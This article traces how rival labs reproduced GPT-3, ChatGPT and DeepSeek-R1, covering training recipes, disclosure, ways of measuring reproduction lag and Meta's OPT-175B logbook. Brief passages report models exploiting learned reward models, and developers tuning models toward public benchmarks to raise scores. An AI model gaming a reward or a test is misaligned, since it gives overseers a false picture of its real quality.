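# How Quickly Rival Labs Reproduced GPT-3, ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

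## Training recipes and what the three releases disclosed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set through training, a long automatic process of small corrections. When a leading AI lab shows that a new training method works, other groups usually try to reproduce it. The reproduction lag is the time from the original release to the first result from another group that matches it by a stated standard.

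Three releases set off especially large efforts of this sort. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to carry out requests. OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in nearly the same way, to the public on 30 November 2022. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long stretch of working (a reasoning trace) before it answers.

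### How developers train a language model

A training recipe is the data, model design, training steps, settings and code used to produce a model. The recipe starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage by far. Developers gather an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so the loss is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats.

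GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues estimated the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. Multiplying six by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens gives roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) had the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the same base model further, answered in two sentences that named Bush as president and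 gave his dates in office.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of that gap. Developers train the model on example prompts paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the responses. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts, a tiny amount of text compared with GPT-3's pretraining data.

SFT teaches a model to imitate responses that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grades come from a second model that has learned what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and had them rank the set, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks up into pairs,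 and on those pairs the team trained a reward model r to minimize

−log σ( r(preferred response) − r(rejected response) )

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the other one. The team then trained the SFT model against these scores on about 31,000 prompts, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). They subtracted a penalty when the model's wording drifted far from where SFT had left it, because a model that chases a learned score too hard tends to find responses that score well and that people don't like.

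Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favored InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had learned more than the tastes of the people grading it.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, so nobody has to rank answers. A program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, chose such checks for reasoning problems because they had found that models learn to exploit a reward model during long training runs. They concede that a dependable check is hard to build for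 tasks like writing, so R1's full recipe mixes RLVR with SFT and reward models.

### Recipe, weights and outputs

A rival can try to reproduce a lab's model by getting its recipe, its weights or its outputs, but getting one does not provide the others. A group with the recipe knows how to make the model, and probably a bigger one, but still has to find the data and pay for the computing. A group with only the weights can run the model on its own machines and train it further, but cannot work out the data and steps that produced it. Researchers call a model "open weights" if its developers release the weights, and "fully open" if they also release the training data and code. Outputs, the text a model writes in reply to prompts, are the easiest to get because anyone with access to a chatbot can collect them.

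Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, requires only access to those outputs. In the simplest form, a group sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves the replies, and uses the pairs for SFT on its own model. This is cheap and fast because the stronger model replaces the human writers. The new model picks up the stronger model's style and some of its skill. But the group has not run the reinforcement learning that created the skill, and it is not much better able to create the next such model. Distillation is therefore a poor test of whether a group can rebuild a recipe, even when the new model scores well.

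DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models and released them the same day as R1. DeepSeek (2025) said the two largest performed on par with o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

Distillation can be hard to detect. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) recounts January 2025 media reports that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge only that some web pages in the pretraining data for R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such text during the final phase of pretraining. Any lab that pretrains on web pages from after ChatGPT's launch has this problem to some degree, which makes it harder to distinguish rebuilding a method from copying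 a model.

### What OpenAI and DeepSeek made public

The table below has separate columns for InstructGPT and ChatGPT because OpenAI documented them so differently. An API lets customers' own programs send prompts to a model.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | InstructGPT (March 2022) | ChatGPT (November 2022) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Published, for eight model sizes | Published: GPT-3's design at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | Withheld, apart from the label "GPT-3.5 series" | Published: 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token |
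| Data | Sources, amounts, mixture and filtering published; the text itself withheld | Prompt counts, task types and labeling instructions published; dataset withheld | Collection method described; amounts and dataset withheld | Kinds of data described; datasets withheld |
| Settings | Published | Published | Withheld | Algorithm and rewards published at release; learning rates, batch sizes and step counts in a later version of the paper |
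| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Published, under a license that permits reuse |
| Outputs | Samples in the paper; API for customers | Samples on public test sets; API for customers | Free public chat website | Chat website and API, with reasoning traces visible |

GPT-3 has the fullest written recipe of the four. Brown and colleagues listed five data sources and their shares of the training mix: 60% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; 22% from a collection of pages that people had linked to; 8% from each of two sets of books; and 3% from Wikipedia. They also explained how they cleaned Common Crawl by training a simple classifier to tell curated text from raw web pages, keeping mostly the pages it rated highly, and removing near-duplicates. That cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Another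 group could follow these steps fairly closely, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell which books to collect, because the paper describes them only as "two internet-based books corpora".

The unreleased code probably mattered as much as the unreleased book data. The GPT-3 paper's credits list people who wrote fast low-level routines for the graphics chips, worked out how to split the model across many chips, and worked on memory use and numerical stability. OpenAI released none of this software. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that one participant compared training at this scale to running a large particle accelerator, since both need many people with different specialties.

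*Introducing ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2022) described ChatGPT's training in a few paragraphs. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, helped by suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, had trainers rank alternative replies, and ran several rounds of PPO. It started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. The company did not disclose the model's size, the amount of data or the settings, but it said the methods were the same as InstructGPT's apart from slight differences in data collection. Anyone who wanted to rebuild ChatGPT could therefore work from the detailed InstructGPT paper, which was already almost nine months old, but they lacked the base model and the conversations.

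DeepSeek overstated R1's openness when it advertised the model as "fully open-source" and mentioned code as well as models in its release notice. Eight days after the release, the AI company Hugging Face announced a project to rebuild the missing parts, and its *Open-R1* points out that DeepSeek had not released the datasets or the code it used for training. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who rate models for the European Open Source AI Index, judged R1 "at best 'open weights'". Even so, DeepSeek released far more than OpenAI had for GPT-3 or ChatGPT, and it explicitly allowed others to train their models on R1's outputs.

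Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek released the training data or training code for any of these models, so every group that tried to repeat the training had to assemble its own dataset and write its own software or adapt someone else's.

### o1, a release without a recipe

R1 was also a reproduction, in this case of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, announced on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's abilities to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" without describing the algorithm, the data or the rewards. The post does show that scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent working on each problem. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces from users and showed a summary instead, citing user experience, the option of monitoring the traces for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage, among other reasons. As a result,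 rivals could not simply distill the traces.

DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1's scores 130 days after o1 was announced. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of problems with a single attempt at each, compared with 74.4% for o1. R1 also earned a higher rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests (2,029 against 1,673), but scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 77.3%). Each company ran its own tests, so a gap of a few points doesn't mean much. DeepSeek had already released a smaller preview of R1 in November 2024, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* (2025) in the newsletter The Batch.

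The work behind R1 took longer than the 130 days. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train it, in early 2024, months before o1 appeared. Because OpenAI never described its method, outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek found the same one. Matching o1's capabilities was therefore a different achievement from rebuilding a known model by a known method. Other groups then had to work from DeepSeek's account. One researcher told Scientific American that "almost all work in 2025 so far" on reinforcement learning for language models may owe something to R1.

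These delays matter partly because they limit how long a leading lab can keep a technique to itself. Once an outside group gets the same result, the lab's lead depends on whatever it has developed since. The delays are also evidence about how fast AI can improve. Turning a published idea into a working copy takes a lot of calendar time, because people have to collect data, debug software and wait for long runs to finish. OpenAI's team discovered after training GPT-3 that a bug had left text from some benchmarks in the training data, and it judged a second run too expensive. This work is probably a large part of what holds progress back if rivals need a year or more to repeat a method that is already public, and a much smaller part if they need only weeks.

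## How a reproduction delay is measured

The 130 days between the announcement of o1 and the release of R1 are one measure of how long DeepSeek took to catch up with OpenAI, but 46 or 258 days would also be defensible. The length of any reproduction delay depends on three choices: which event starts the clock, what result counts as a match, and which event stops the clock.

### Starting and stopping the clock

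A lab can finish training a model long before anyone outside hears of it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the end of GPT-4's training 218 days before OpenAI released it in March 2023. That is early August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's launch. A company that matched GPT-4 exactly a year after its release would have been about 19 months behind OpenAI, measured from the end of training.

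The delay in reproducing ChatGPT can be measured from the product's release or from the InstructGPT paper. Starting with the paper makes every delay almost nine months longer.

The date from which a reproduction delay is counted depends on the question. A measure of how long a lab's lead lasted would start at the end of training, though labs seldom publish that date. To measure how fast other groups can follow, the count has to start on the day they could have learned that the method works. Knowing that it works can matter more than having the instructions. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, and mainly lacked the knowledge of how useful it would be.

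The end date of a delay is as ambiguous as the start date. DeepMind had its Gopher model 7 months after the GPT-3 paper, but its own paper on Gopher came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. The study's headline figure is 7 months, which makes DeepMind look quick because it counts from GPT-3's publication to a date when Gopher was still unpublished.

Comparing releases with releases is more consistent, but it brings in how long each lab sat on its model. Write h for the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Then:

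lag between releases = lag between training runs + h(rival) − h(leader)

If the leader releases its model 218 days after training ends and the rival releases its own after 30, the gap between the releases will be 188 days shorter than the gap between the ends of training. A longer wait by the leader can therefore shorten the published lag even if no lab trains faster.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the delay up to the day a model's weights become public. That suits people who want to run the model themselves, but it leaves out rivals that catch up and keep their weights private. For example, it excludes Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models, dates to 19 December 2024, a month before R1.

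### What counts as a match

The strictest standard is a rerun, in which another group follows the same method and gets similar scores. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier made this standard precise by counting a model as a replication if it was trained from random starting weights, had an architecture identical to the original's, and scored within 2% of the original on the same standard benchmark tests.

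Cottier calls his 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because Meta's paper on OPT-175B, its attempt to copy GPT-3, described the model's performance as "comparable" to GPT-3's. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just passed. Cottier later wrote that if he started the project again, he probably wouldn't class OPT-175B as a successful replication.

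The rule also leaves out the training data and most of the training procedure, so a group could pass with quite different text. It would also fail a group that followed OpenAI's procedure on a slightly better architecture. The rule fits pretraining much better than the later stages, because groups that repeat R1's reinforcement learning normally start from an existing base model, and the requirement of "random starting weights" excludes them. A fairer test for them would be whether scores rise by a similar amount when they start from a comparable base model and use the same kind of reward.

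A capability match is a looser standard that only requires the rival to reach the same benchmark scores, by any method. Most published lags use this standard because anyone with access to a model can test it, while outsiders can't inspect how a closed lab trained it. But a distilled model passes as easily as one whose makers rebuilt the whole training recipe.

Another standard measures the delay until people can download a model of equal quality. It adds a requirement about access but shows the least about know-how, because one group does the work and everyone else gets the result. After Meta offered OPT-175B to approved researchers, Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could download it, none of whom needed to know how to train such a model.

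The study also distinguishes four routes by which a model or method spreads. In open publication, the makers release it or allow others to, as DeepSeek did with R1's weights. Replication is the rerun under the 2% rule. Incremental research makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a result that is as good or better. In multiple discovery, two groups arrive at the same idea independently. Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part so far.

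The measured delay depends heavily on whether incremental research counts as reproduction. For GPT-3, the lag is 23 months, ending with OPT-175B, if only explicit replications count, but it ends earlier, with Gopher, if incremental research counts too. Cottier found nine GPT-3-class models that came out of incremental research before OPT-175B, so the strict count misses most of rivals' work in those two years.

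Multiple discovery also complicates the measurement, because a group that would have reached the same result anyway isn't reproducing anything. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published, about six months would have passed before someone else built a model as capable as GPT-3 or found the scaling laws behind it, which describe how a model's loss falls predictably as its size, data and computing grow. His 90% interval runs from one month to 18, so the estimate is very rough. The same problem applies to R1, since DeepSeek already had its GRPO training method before o1 appeared and probably developed part of its recipe in parallel with OpenAI.

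### Dating a match with an index

An index boils a model's results on many benchmarks down to one number, which lets researchers compare models that came out years apart. The usual calculation, which *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) sets out explicitly, takes an open-weight model released on date D with index score S:

lag = D − T

Here T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or higher. In June 2026, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is the lag. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, but the calculation doesn't use that score, because the remaining gap in scores is measured separately.

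Building the index is harder than subtracting the dates. Models rarely take all the same tests, and old tests become too easy to tell new models apart. Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from item response theory, a technique that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In the simplest version of the theory, a model with ability a answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

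σ(a − b)

where σ is the same squashing function as in the reward model's loss. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. A model that does well on hard questions ends up with a high ability even if nobody gave it the easy ones.

When an index relies on today's hardest tests, models from 2023 all score near the minimum, and their order is largely noise. *How far behind is open-source AI?* manually removed Solar Mini, an early-2024 model, because the paper's index ranked it above open models that had been stronger at the time.

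The lag also grows after release day until a better open-weight model comes out. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became public on 4 November 2026, and Raschka put the model 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Epoch AI computes its figure by measuring the lag of the best open-weight model on each day of a period and averaging over the days. Averages of this kind are therefore longer than release-day lags for the same models.

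Epoch AI also counts an open model as matching a closed one if it falls slightly short. It draws many random resamples of its benchmark results, recalculates its index on each, and treats the open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of them. By that rule, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average would be six months. Worse data can shorten the measured lag under the 5% rule, because wider margins of error let more models qualify.

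### Three lags for o1 and R1

OpenAI first released an early version of o1, called o1-preview. Epoch AI dates the finished o1 to 5 December 2024. DeepSeek released an improved version of R1, called R1-0528, on 28 May 2025.

| Index | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 days |
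| SemiAnalysis composite | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 258 days |

The 130-day figure comes from Raschka. o1-preview was the first closed model to score at least as high as R1 on the Progress Index, so T is 12 September.

The 46-day lag comes from putting Epoch AI's scores into the same formula. R1 scores 139.9 on this index, above o1-preview (136.0) and below the finished o1 (142.8), so T moves forward to 5 December. DeepSeek plainly did not build R1 in the 46 days after that. The lag is short because R1 scored slightly too high to be paired with o1-preview, and the next closed model up happened to be recent. Epoch AI's margins of error are wide (137.4 to 145.2 for R1, 132.9 to 143.1 for o1-preview), so R1 could easily have been paired with o1-preview instead. Where few closed models have scores close to the one being matched, a point or two on the index can move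 the lag by months.

Cloutier and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started from o1-preview, the first closed model of what they call the reasoning era, and looked for the first open-weight model to reach its level. Their tests included the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They scaled the scores so that the era's best result equaled 100, then averaged them. R1 fell 12.1 points short of o1-preview. R1-0528 reached that level with a score of 78, about eight and a half months after o1-preview.

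Part of the disagreement may come from which version of o1 is used to represent OpenAI. Epoch AI's scores put R1 ahead of o1-preview and behind the finished o1. If the 12.1-point gap is between R1 and the finished o1, the count should arguably start in December, which shortens the delay from 258 days to 174.

Of these numbers, 130 days is probably the best measure of the time between a public demonstration and a rival's comparable result. R1 was at least roughly level with o1-preview on two of the three indexes, and DeepSeek could first see what OpenAI had in September 2024. The figure still measures only how long it took to match a capability.

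### Noise in a 30-problem test

Two models can also match by luck, especially on a short test. The AIME has 30 problems a year. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each one. The standard error, a measure of how far a single run's score tends to stray from the true rate, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084

or about 8 points. Roughly one run in three will score below 62% or above 78%. For two equally good models that each take the test once, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points. The 5.4 points by which R1 beat o1 on the 2024 AIME amount to fewer than two problems.

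Testers reduce the noise by giving a model each problem many times and averaging the results. Hugging Face collected 64 responses per problem, which cuts the error from rerunning the test by a factor of √64, or 8, to about one point. But the test still has only 30 problems, and if a year's set happens to suit one model, averaging doesn't remove that advantage.

Hugging Face retested the largest model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and got 63.0% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 70.0% for the same weights. DeepSeek's paper gives a range of 4 to 64 responses per question but not the number for each benchmark, and Hugging Face thinks this likely explains the differences. If DeepSeek used four responses, its figure would have an error of about 4 points, so a 7-point gap wouldn't be very surprising. If it used 64, the error would be about one point, and the gap would need some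 other cause, such as different settings. Either way, a 2% rule applied to this benchmark alone would have rejected the model as a replica, even though the weights were the same.

### Models and attempts that go uncounted

Index lags have errors that more careful testing won't fix, and two of them make followers look closer than they are. One is that closed labs may have better models than the ones they release, as both Raschka and Epoch AI caution. If the leading lab privately had a model with the same score before its public release, the true lag is longer than the measured one. For GPT-4, the correction would add 218 days.

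Developers can also train for the test. Cloutier and colleagues point out that building practice tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark, and running reinforcement learning on them, can raise a model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own composite, but the SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and thinks heavier tuning toward public benchmarks is a plausible reason. The subject of the test also matters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on cyber skills.

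Attempts that fail or stall have no date D to put in the formula. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open-weight models but uses 23 in its calculation, because a model counts only if it beat every earlier open model. Rethink Priorities knew of two groups that had explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3, Meta and the volunteer collective EleutherAI. EleutherAI had not succeeded by the time of the study, so the 23-month lag is based on Meta alone. When patients are still alive at the end of a trial, medical researchers record their survival time as "at least this long" instead of dropping them. Doing the same here would require a list of every serious attempt, including those that groups quietly abandoned.

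Hugging Face's Open-R1 project divided its work into three steps. Its page marks the first, distilling R1's reasoning traces into smaller models, as complete in May 2025. The other two, which involve rebuilding R1's reinforcement learning, have no completion date.

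## Reproducing GPT-3's pretraining

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described most of the method for pretraining a similar model. Meta and EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3, and about ten other developers wanted a comparable model. All of them still had to collect hundreds of billions of tokens, get enough chips, and keep those chips training a single model for weeks.

### Text, chips and a stable run

Text cost much less than computing. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that GPT-3's unprocessed dataset would cost about $660,000 to produce, and that a typical project of this kind spent around 31 times as much on computing. For *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), Meta started from collections that other researchers had already made. It combined news and books from an earlier model's training data, parts of the Pile (a large public dataset from EleutherAI), and the longest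 chain of replies from each Reddit thread. Removing near-duplicates left about 180 billion tokens, so a run of 300 billion tokens goes through the text roughly 1.7 times. Meta left out several parts of the Pile because they tended to make training unstable in tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the total computing, C:

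C = 6ND

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues used Nvidia V100 chips, which can each do at most 125 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, 1,000 of them would need 29 days. Training runs are slower in practice because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from each other. EleutherAI reached 38% of its chips' maximum speed on its largest model, and Meta reached 47%. At 40%, the 1,000 V100s would need 73 days.

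In a run that long, machines break and the training can collapse. The loss should fall slowly, but sometimes it shoots up and never comes back down. One cause is the 16-bit number format that developers use to save time and memory. It cannot hold values above 65,504, and it rounds very small values to zero. To protect the small values, the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before calculating the corrections to the parameters, then divides the corrections by the same factor. If a number overflows, the software lowers the factor and tries again. In Meta's run, the factor sometimes dropped to zero and the loss shot up.

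Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, describe more than 30 failed trials before they could train their model of Chinese and English at full scale. They noticed that a collapse usually came a few steps after a spike in the size of the corrections, and that the spikes usually started in the embedding layer, the part of the model that turns each token into a list of numbers. Their fix was to replace each embedding e with

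αe + (1 − α) · stop(e)

where stop(e) has the same value as e but passes no correction back. The model's predictions stay the same, and the embedding layer gets only a fraction α of each correction. Setting α to 0.1 removed most of the spikes. OpenAI never disclosed how it had kept GPT-3 stable, so each group that followed had to find a method of its own.

### Who built a GPT-3-like model, and when

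The table covers GPT-3's closest followers up to August 2022. Most of the dates and judgments come from Cottier's survey, and several of the training dates are his estimates.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training finished | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PanGu-α | Huawei with Chinese research institutes | 207 | Around December 2020 | April 2021 | Weaker |
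| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 | Unknown | May 2021 | Unclear |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 | Around June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | 137 | Unknown | September 2021 | Probably weaker |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 245 | Unknown | October 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | Unknown | October 2021 | Better |
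| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 | Unknown | December 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 | January 2022 | February 2022 | Weaker |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | Unknown | March 2022 | Better |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | Around November 2021 | April 2022 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | January 2022 | May 2022 | Disputed |
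| BLOOM | BigScience, an open research workshop | 176 | July 2022 | July 2022 | Weaker |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | 130 | July 2022 | August 2022 | Probably better |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. PanGu-α has more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, and Cottier estimates its training compute at 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's. Estimates of HyperCLOVA's training compute differ more than tenfold. One database lists 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, while multiplying six by the parameter count and Naver's announced 560 billion tokens gives 6.9 × 10²³. Cottier gave even odds that HyperCLOVA was at least as capable as GPT-3.

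Gopher was the first model better than GPT-3. Cottier thinks DeepMind could have avoided about nine months of its year-long wait to publish it, and that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

Gopher finished training seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but that gap overstates how quickly DeepMind could react, because DeepMind was already working toward a large model when OpenAI published. Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google took about 18 months to pass GPT-3, with PaLM. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent even before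 OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

From cases like these, Cottier concludes that the two labs lacked insight into scaling, not resources. He thinks DeepMind was ahead of Google because it had been more attentive. He relies on only a few interviews, and people may remember their old priorities as clearer than they were. The computing figures support his view, though. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, well above GPT-3's total, so Google had plainly been willing to use that much computing on a language model.

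### Computing and skilled staff

A lack of money and experience held back almost everyone else. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model comparable to it came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with a university or a state. He estimated that the average project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81.

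The comparison with salaries makes skilled staff look less important than they were, because good engineers also reduce the computing bill. Cottier's cost model can be written as

cost = K × Q × p × d / U

Here Q is the number of FLOP in the final training run, p is the list price per FLOP on a chip running at full speed, and d is the fraction of the list price the group pays. U is the fraction of full speed its software achieves. K is the ratio of total computing, including tests and failed runs, to the computing in the final run.

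For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP on Google Cloud's A100 chips in 2022, Q × p is about $816,000. A top lab that owns its machines (d = 0.3), runs them at half speed (U = 0.5) and uses twice the final run's computing, including tests (K = 2), spends just under $1 million. A less experienced team that rents at a discount (d = 0.63), reaches 30% of full speed (U = 0.3) and uses five times the final run's computing (K = 5) spends $8.6 million. Cottier estimates that four people with two years of combined relevant experience could manage the $8.6 million version, while only three to seven labs in the world could manage the cheaper one. The inputs are rough guesses, and he allows for a factor-of-two error.

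EleutherAI had experience training language models but lacked the money to reproduce GPT-3. Sid Black, who did the largest share of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that replicating GPT-3 was the collective's founding goal. Its volunteers had trained several models with 1 to 6 billion parameters on chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but that program could not provide enough computing for GPT-3. CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted someone to test its hardware, then donated better chips. EleutherAI spent none of its own money on computing for GPT-NeoX-20B and used about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of GPT-3's total. It limited the model to 20 billion parameters mainly because that was what the donated chips allowed. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the group didn't have enough computing to use as much on tests as on training,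 and "probably got a bit lucky" that the run worked.

Other groups outside the big companies also relied on donors. French state research agencies gave about €3 million for BLOOM's training, and the startup Zhipu.AI lent Tsinghua University 768 A100 chips for 60 days. Zeng and colleagues sized GLM-130B to run on a single server, then trained it on as many tokens as they could in the 60 days. Its accuracy was still rising when the time ran out.

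### Meta's logbook

Meta made the closest copy of GPT-3. It is also the best documented, because Meta released its engineers' 114-page logbook along with the model. Susan Zhang, who led the work, described it at a workshop in December 2022, and *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes on her talk.

Zhang had five engineers, about 1,000 A100 chips and three months. The team calculated that the training run needed 33 days of continuous computing, which left roughly two months for choosing the settings. About ten false starts took up the first month. The engineers began with settings from another Meta model and moved toward those in the GPT-3 paper, often reversing their changes. A bug in the code that split matrix calculations across chips made some of these runs useless. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes built around the logbook, quotes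 the team's reminder that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, which gave the engineers a strong reason to launch a run before they fully trusted it.

The team abandoned Run 11, its first attempt at the full job, when it became unstable. Run 12, which was restarted many times, produced the final model. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model, training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and the chips did useful work for between 52% and 59% of that time. The notes give a total of 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, over a third more than 6ND predicts for 300 billion tokens, so the formula is best read as a minimum.

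Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones, and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They swapped out more than 100 machines in two months, and estimate that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

Handling the collapses in training took more judgment. When the loss rose sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. They looked for a copy from which the model's internal values would shrink again rather than keep growing. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but switched back when progress stalled. They overlooked bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a much wider range than the one they used, which BLOOM's developers adopted the following year.

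These decisions make OPT-175B itself hard to reproduce. Zhang told the workshop that the team had no formal process for its experiments and settled most questions by debate. Another group could copy every published setting, but it would have different machine failures and collapses, and would also have to improvise.

Big developers have since automated much of this work. sam.onl (2026) compares OPT's restarts with Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which used about 16,000 newer chips for 54 days. That run failed 419 times, about once every three hours, and software handled 99% of the recoveries.

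### Why the copy cost less than the original

Cottier estimated that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million and OpenAI $12 million. With experiments and failed runs included, his estimates are $6 million and $49 million.

Better chips account for most of the difference. The A100 that Meta used can do 312 trillion FLOP per second, 2.5 times as many as the V100. It also has 2.5 times the memory, so fewer chips can hold the model. Cottier estimated an overall efficiency gain of up to six times, and Google Cloud charged about the same for either chip in 2022.

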